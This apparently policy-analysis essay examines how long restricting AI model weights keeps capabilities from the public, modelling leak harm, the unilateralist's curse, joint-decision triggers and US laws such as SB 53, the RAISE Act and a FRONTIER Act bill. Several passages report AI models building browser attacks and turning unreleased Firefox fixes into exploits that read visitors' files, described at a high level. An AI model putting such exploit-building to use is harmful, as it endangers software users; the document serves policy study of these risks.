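Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long restricting a model's release keeps an ability out of public hands. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic describe it as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without help, and say that GLM-5.3, which can be downloaded, can now do so too. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports a test in which models try to attack the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On that test, the restricted model was about four months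 ahead of a downloadable one.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reasons to stress the danger, but other assessments partly support its view. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI later called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Epoch AI's broader measure puts GLM-5.3 level with models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may have caught up at building browser attacks but still be behind at other kinds of hacking.

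Kapoor and colleagues gave a low estimate for cyber risk partly because they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Both assumptions looked reasonable in early 2024. Under the framework's sixth step, the estimate needs to be redone for models that can build working attacks, and the mild outcome of the LLaMA leak is little help in predicting the result.

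### A leak four months early

If a developer's new model leaks four months before someone would have published an equally capable open model, the leak gives the public access to that capability four months early. After those four months, the leaked copy adds almost nothing to what the public can already do, although nobody can recall it.

The harm done in those months depends on how defenders would have used the time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Suppose the developer gives them hosted access at month 0 and they need time to fix the flaws the model can exploit. Without a leak, attackers can exploit those flaws only from month 4 until the defenders finish, but a leak lets attackers start at once.

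| Months defenders need | Months of exposure without a leak | Months of exposure with a leak | Added by the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 32 | 36 | 4 |

The leak adds at most four months of exposure, but its relative effect depends on how long defenders need to make repairs. If they need three months, the leak causes all the exposure. If they need three years, it adds only an eighth to the exposure they would have faced anyway. In that case, persuading other developers not to publish an equivalent, or speeding up the repairs, would protect them more than preventing the leak.

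The example assumes that the equivalent arrives at month 4, which requires someone to publish it. Governments might forbid that, or developers might judge the capability too dangerous. If there is a 50% chance that an equivalent appears after four months and a 50% chance that none appears within five years, the leak advances public access by an expected 32 months over those five years. Any leak of a dangerous capability therefore becomes much more serious if developers have agreed to hold that capability back. A measured lag applies only while open developers are free to publish and choose to do so.

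A leak of an older model matters less. If the model had already been in use for three months when its weights leaked, the public would gain only one month. The leak would add more than this count suggests if it also sped up other developers, who might study the weights or train their own models on the leaked model's answers.

### When four months matter

Four months matter a great deal when defenders have a specific job they can finish in that time. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early use of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After defenders find a flaw, the software's owner has to write a repair and users have to install it. A leak in April would have let attackers search for the same flaws while that work was going on.

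Software makers also expose users when they publish a fix before delivering it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It did this for six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 Firefox patches into working attacks on its own. Mozilla ships a new Firefox version roughly every four weeks, so a leak four months early would let attackers try this on about four more releases. Mozilla could remove much of the danger by delivering fixes as soon as it publishes them, and would then gain less from a longer wait before attackers get such a model.

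A few months also matter if a single incident could be catastrophic, such as the engineered pandemic Dario Amodei warned of. Four months would add little to defences that take years to build, but a leak would still give an attacker four more months to try. If the chance of an attack were 0.5% a month, the leak would add about two percentage points to the total risk, which is a lot if millions of people might die. Nobody has measured that chance.

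The same four months matter little if nobody uses them to prepare, as seems to have been true of LLaMA. They also matter little if the hard part of a crime doesn't depend on the model. For disinformation, Kapoor and colleagues think running believable accounts and evading moderators is likely to cost more than writing the posts. Cost also does little to limit misuse once people have the weights. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus.

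### Evidence that would settle the added harm

Experiments could measure how much a leak would add before one happens. Researchers would give one group of volunteers the restricted model without its safeguards, and a similar group the best open model and ordinary hosted services. Both groups would attempt the same task, such as building a working attack on an isolated copy of real software. If they did equally well, a leak would add little for that task. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison whenever a much better open model came out, and write new tasks so that neither model could rely on memorised answers.

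To measure actual harm, investigators would need to record which model an attacker used. Police who seize a computer could note any model files on it, and companies that rent out processors could report which open models appeared in confirmed cases of abuse. Investigators would have to record cases involving hosted models in the same way, or the better-monitored models would look more dangerous.

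The release of GLM-5.3 allows a test on a larger scale. Security firms could count the attacks that exploited a published fix before users received it, in the months before and after August 2026. If there were normally ten such attacks a month, chance could move a four-month total of 40 up or down by about 12, so only an increase of roughly 30% or more would be detectable. Even a clear rise might have other causes, such as better closed models. Comparing software whose fixes reach users immediately with software whose fixes are delayed would help separate the open model's effect from these causes, because a capable open model should increase this kind of attack mainly where fixes are delayed.

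## Where a joint-decision rule could draw the line

A joint decision takes time and gives rivals or officials a say in one company's business, so it is justified only when a developer acting alone might well make a serious mistake that it couldn't undo. Giving out weights only sometimes carries that risk, because the chance of a leak and the harm from one both vary so much. A rule that covered every hand-over would delay many harmless ones, while a rule limited to publication would not have covered the hand-overs that led to the LLaMA and miqu leaks.

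### The curse in numbers

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an early version of the 2016 paper, work out how often a group goes wrong when any member can act alone. Suppose that N developers could each release a similar model, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. If each developer has a probability p of wrongly judging the release safe, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

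1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release a model, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it.

Gated access lowers this figure because some gated models' weights stay private. If mistaken developers gate their models and the weights leak with probability 20%, each of the five developers has a 2% chance of causing a harmful leak, and the chance that at least one does is about 10%.

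| Chance that a gated release leaks | Harmful leak from one developer | Harmful leak from at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 60% | 6% | 27% |
| 100% (same as publishing) | 10% | 41% |

A joint decision can prevent many more harmful leaks if gated weights usually leak than if they rarely do. If there is a 1% chance that the weights leak from a partner, five developers acting separately cause a harmful leak about once in 200 such situations.

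These figures assume that all five developers have comparable models and are equally likely to misjudge them. They also assume that a model does no harm unless it leaks, which leaves out harm by the partners themselves. Finally, they assume that the developers err independently, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If the developers all rely on the same outside testers, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance of a wrongful release is about 25%. A majority vote would reduce it only to about 5%, because a vote can't correct an error that everyone shares.

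The 10% error rate is also a fairly favorable assumption about the developers. Bostrom and colleagues model each party's estimate as the true value plus a random error, and measure value in units of the error's standard deviation. A 10% error rate corresponds to a true value of about −1.3 for the release. At −1, each developer wrongly favors release about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five releases the model rises to 58%. At −0.5, that chance is 84%. The curse is therefore worst in close cases, where a mistake usually does less harm.

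Under the same assumptions, the five developers would approve the harmful release 0.9% of the time if they decided by majority vote, and almost never if they all had to agree. But a unanimity rule would also block 41% of good releases if each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to one. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this problem with the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused.

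Developers could also reduce the risk without meeting. In the 2013 paper, each party recognizes that it will decide the outcome only if it is the most optimistic, so it acts only if its estimate is well above zero. With four parties, the best cut-off is about one standard deviation. If five developers used that cut-off, the chance of the harmful release in the first example would fall from 41% to about 5.5%. But this works well only if each developer knows roughly how many others could release such a model and trusts them to be equally cautious. Companies that keep their models secret often can't know how many others could release one.

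### The single developer's test

A developer that is considering gated access can compare what it gains if the weights stay private with what it loses if they leak. Let G be the gain, L the loss and q the probability of a leak. The expected result is (1 − q)G − qL, which is positive only if

q < G/(G + L).

If the loss would be nine times the gain, gated access is worthwhile only when the chance of a leak is below 10%. If the loss would be 999 times the gain, the chance must be below 0.1%.

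The gain from sharing weights has to be measured against hosted access, which a developer can usually offer instead. Suppose that sharing is worth 10 to the developer if the weights don't leak and −32 if they do, while hosting is worth 8. Compared with doing nothing, the developer gains 10 or loses 32, so a leak probability of up to about 24% looks acceptable. Compared with hosting, the developer gains only 2 or loses 40, and the limit falls to about 5%. Many gated releases that look sensible compared with doing nothing would probably fail this stricter test.

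Gated access to LLaMA made sense only if the gain was at least 49 times the loss from a leak, given the 98% chance of a leak estimated earlier for Meta's 4,000 recipients. Meta may have thought it was, since it published the next version. But a developer that expects almost no loss from a leak has little reason to restrict access.

The developer also has to count the public's losses. A leak might cause losses of 40 to the company, in sales and embarrassment, and 990 to the public. With a gain of 10, the company would accept up to a 20% chance of a leak if it counted its own loss, but no more than 1% if it counted the public's. A company that counted only its own loss and put the chance at 10% would therefore go ahead with a release it ought to abandon, even if all its estimates were accurate. This argument for giving others a say doesn't depend on the unilateralist's curse. The curse adds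 to the problem because G, L and q are all guesses, and the developer with the most optimistic guesses will be the first to pass its own test.

### Four triggers

A joint-decision rule needs a trigger, meaning a condition that obliges a developer to get agreement before it acts. Four are worth comparing:

- **Any readable copy.** The rule applies whenever an outside organisation receives weights that it could read and copy.
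- **Number of recipients.** The rule applies when more than a set number of outsiders could copy the file, say 50 people.
- **Capability and security.** The rule applies when a model exceeds an agreed level of dangerous capability and the recipient's security falls short of the level agreed for such a model.
- **Public release.** The rule applies only when anyone may download the weights.

| Case | Any readable copy | Over 50 people | Capability and security | Public release |
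|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| miqu, by 2024 | Applies | Unknown | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| GPT-2's partners, 2019 | Applies to those given weights | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Cloud host running a leading model | Applies | Usually doesn't apply | Applies if the host's security is too low | Doesn't apply |
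| Encrypted on-site deployment | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Depends on tests of the hardware | Doesn't apply |

The any-copy trigger would have caught both leaks. It would also have required OpenAI to get joint approval before sharing GPT-2 with four research partners that apparently kept it private. Its worst errors involve cloud hosts. A company that rents machines to a developer can often read the weights in memory, so a strict version of the rule would require joint agreement before most developers could run their own products. Exempting rented machines would solve that problem, but it would also exempt hosts with poor security. The trigger wouldn't apply to an encrypted deployment, which is right if the protected processor works but a serious omission if the customer can break into it.

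A rule based on the number of recipients would have covered LLaMA, which went to so many people that a leak was likely. It would have missed miqu if it counted organisations, because Mistral gave the model to only "a few selected customers". Nobody outside the company knows how many of those customers' employees could copy the file, so it is unclear whether counting individuals would have covered it. The rule would also have applied to OPT-175B, which Meta gave to 668 approved entities without any known leak, and probably to AlphaFold 3. It would not apply to a release to one careless recipient, however dangerous the model. Developers could avoid the rule by releasing a model to 50 people at a time, unless it counted everyone who had ever held a copy.

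The capability-and-security trigger would have missed both leaks, but that may be the right result, since little harm from either is on record and the burden of a joint decision would have outweighed the harm it prevented. The trigger would apply to a model among the best at hacking on a cloud host with ordinary commercial security, where a leak would matter most. It could miss a dangerous model if somebody discovered a dangerous use after the tests, or if a developer held back effort in testing so that the model scored below the limit. A committee could also set the limit badly. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 over worries that now look excessive, and a shared body might well have agreed.

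A rule triggered by public release would have applied to none of the five cases. Its advocates could reply that only publication makes a leak certain, and that developers can already punish a partner who breaks a contract. But a company that feared being refused permission to publish would have a reason to use very loose gated access instead. Meta kept an access form for Llama 2 after it had stopped asking for research credentials, and a rule that counted any access form as a restriction would have treated the model as restricted.

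Of the four, the combination of capability and security comes closest to the single developer's test, because capability largely determines L and security largely determines q. A shared body could use the test to set the required security. If it judged the loss from a model's leak to be 999 times the gain, it would require partners to show that their chance of losing the weights was below 0.1%, and it would have to refuse if none could. The any-copy trigger would be more useful as a duty to notify than as a duty to ask permission. Developers would report each hand-over to the shared body, which would then know how many copies existed if somebody later found a dangerous use for the model.

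### Limited release in American law

The main federal study is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote for President Biden after receiving 332 public comments. It covers models whose developers have released the weights to the public, and mentions giving weights to vetted researchers as a more limited form of sharing. The threshold for "widely available" remains vague. GitHub told the agency that anything posted online is obscure by default, and that wide availability depends on whether people discover and share it.

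The background chapter of NTIA's *AI Model Weights* nevertheless cites press coverage of the leak of LLaMA, a gated model, to support the claim that people can strip the safeguards from open models and share the modified versions.

NTIA's list of possible restrictions includes licences for companies that receive weights and a government agency that would review the terms of a release at each stage as access widened. Either would come close to a joint decision, with the government as the second party. NTIA recommended neither. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions in 2024 or to rule them out later, and advised the government to track how long capabilities take to reach open models after first appearing in closed ones. It called this period the "policymaking runway" and said that restrictions work best before it ends. Recent estimates suggest the runway is about four months,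 which is short for an agency that would first have to gather evidence and then write a rule.

Federal officials went further for exports in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many foreign recipients. Published weights were exempt, so a developer that needed a licence to send a model to one foreign partner would not have needed one to publish the same weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

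State legislators have since required developers to publish reports rather than seek permission. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, even a single partner. Developers covered by the law's fuller requirements must also describe how they protect "unreleased" weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. It is unclear whether weights that a partner already holds still count as unreleased, although the protection would matter most for those weights.

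New York's equivalent, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the Assembly's version of the amended text, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers both hosted access and delivery of the weights, so the developer owes the same report in either case. The definition excludes cases where the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception might cover partners like those OpenAI chose to study GPT-2, and it might also cover a research release like LLaMA's, although that release reached thousands of people.

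New York's RAISE Act would not have covered LLaMA because training it took too little computation. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and SB 53 has the same threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, which has 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, that took about 5.5 × 10^23 calculations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

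New York's legislators also narrowed the duty to report leaks. Under the earlier wording that National Law Review describes, reportable incidents included theft, "inadvertent release" and escape of model weights. The amended text covers unauthorised access to weights or their removal only if it results in death or bodily injury. However large LLaMA had been, its developer would not have had to report the leak under this rule until somebody was hurt, and by then the copies would have spread.

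The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would drop that condition. It would require developers to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, whether or not anyone had been harmed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The rule would give other developers' regulators early notice of a leak, but if a partner's employee quietly copied the file, the leak would still go unreported.

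The bill defines deployment almost exactly as New York's act does, with the same exception for development and evaluation. Unlike the act, it treats releasing weights as a possible "substantial modification" of a model, which requires a new transparency report if the change calls for a fresh risk assessment. In that case, a company that had hosted a model for a year would have to report again before publishing the weights. The bill doesn't define releasing, so it is unclear whether giving the weights to one partner would count. If a deployment is confidential for security reasons, as o3's at Los Alamos might be, the developer could send its report privately to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and publish it later.

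The bill contains one real veto. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment, or internal use after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would last 45 days and final ones 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. But the Secretary would need evidence of present or impending danger, so a developer could give its weights to partners as long as the risk seemed distant. An order issued after a leak would stop the developer but not the people who already had copies.

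Neither the bill nor the two state laws require anyone's agreement before an ordinary hand-over. They impose a duty to publish information, with a trigger that is in effect even broader than any readable copy, since hosted access also sets it off. The bill would also override closely related state laws such as SB 53 and New York's act. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, several analysts objected that this would happen before the federal system was in place, leaving a period with neither the state laws nor a federal system.

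### What the companies have promised

Developers' own safety frameworks come closer to the capability-and-security trigger, although each company judges its own case. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, since rewritten, required the company to document how a model that crossed a capability threshold would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

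The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before the company deployed a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability was "Critical". OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One company's hasty release could therefore lead another to loosen its rules, and a joint decision might prevent this.

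Google DeepMind's framework goes furthest in recognising that one company's security isn't enough. It calls for the whole field to adopt the security level it recommends for models that could automate AI research, but it sets up no body to enforce this.

In February 2025 Meta published a framework with thresholds for release. The company would withhold a model in its "high" risk category and limit access to a core research team, and it would stop development of a "critical" one. On paper, this leaves little room for a wide gated release like LLaMA's at dangerous levels of capability. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had just published its most advanced models without a public assessment against the framework, and that the framework did not commit the company to publishing one. They found that Mistral, whose weights had leaked from a customer, had published only a framework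 for moderating inputs, with no further capability tests.

An outsider can't tell from these documents whether a company applied its own rule to a particular partner. Anthropic and OpenAI could each follow their own framework and still reach opposite decisions about similar models, because each sets its own thresholds. A shared rule would at least need common thresholds, even if the companies still made their own decisions.

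### Outside safety research

NTIA warned that restrictions on weights would make advanced models less transparent and slow research on safety, security and bias. This is a strong objection to the any-copy trigger. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often need the weights, and universities have few other ways to check companies' claims. If an approval took a month and an equivalent open model usually appeared within four months, researchers would lose a quarter of the time when special access was most useful.

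The capability-and-security trigger would do less damage, since most models fall below any plausible danger threshold and would need no approval. Researchers could study models above the threshold on the developer's machines or in a secure laboratory. Some experiments would become slower or impossible, and the developer could refuse to let critics use its machines. A shared body that approved researchers as well as releases, which Seger and colleagues suggested for other reasons, would limit such refusals.

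Exempting research altogether would be a mistake, because both LLaMA and Stable Diffusion leaked from research releases. New York's exception for evaluation is reasonable in a law that only requires a report, but in a rule requiring consent it would exempt the kind of transfer that has most often led to leaks.

### Entrenching large firms

A committee of leading developers that decides who may receive weights would have reason to refuse a future rival. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories in July 2026 of trying to "eliminate their open source competition" with the government's help, according to Transformer.

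The danger of favouring large closed firms depends heavily on what triggers the rule. A rule that covered only public release would restrict companies that publish weights but leave closed developers free to share theirs with cloud hosts and corporate customers. To avoid this, the rule should also cover partner-only access. If the trigger were based on the model's capabilities and the recipient's security, OpenAI would have to justify giving a dangerous model to a poorly protected partner, just as an open developer would have to justify publishing one.

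A rule that covers both would still burden open developers more. Large companies can afford secure partners and lawyers to argue for them, while an open developer can't show that the whole public meets a security level. Most members of the deciding body should therefore have no stake in the companies, and the body should have to publish its reasons for refusing.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors that restrict what they sell. A pact among five AI companies not to license weights without the others' consent would look very much like such an agreement. Safety would be a weak defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures.

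The American Institute of Physics page *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists a House bill, introduced on the same day as the Frontier Act, to clarify how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Sharing information could help developers correct each other's errors before anyone acted, which is the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues put first. The bill would not allow developers to vote on one another's releases.

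The safer legal course is for a government agency to decide, or for Congress to explicitly authorise a joint body. Companies could still give advice. Bostrom and colleagues mention that, after two studies that some people thought useful for making bioweapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such material and seek outside advice about publishing them. AI developers could similarly consult the same independent reviewers and then each make their own decision. Outside advice would carry less legal risk than a veto but would do less to counter the unilateralist's curse, because a determined developer could ignore it.

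### Developers who do not join

A rule that binds only some developers leaves the others free to release their weights. Transformer observed that Chinese companies tend to publish theirs, and NTIA argued more generally that American restrictions can't remove a risk if other countries with capable developers don't adopt them.

Partial membership would still help if the outsiders were about as careful as the members. Suppose four of the five developers release only if three of them agree, the fifth acts alone, and each still has a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful release. The rule cuts the chance that somebody releases the model from 41% to about 10%, nearly all of it from the outsider. If the outsider favours open release and would go ahead 60% of the time, the rule cuts that chance only from 74% to 60%. The members would then bear most of the burden of the rule and prevent little.

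By the late 1970s, according to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it without needing any of the four governments to disclose it. Similarly, a developer outside an agreement could train an equivalent of a model that all the members had kept private.

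A joint rule would delay the release of a dangerous capability for as long as the members were ahead of everyone else, so a shorter lead makes the delay harder to justify. Members could let a restriction lapse once an outsider published an equivalent, so that they didn't keep bearing the burdens of secrecy after the capability was public.
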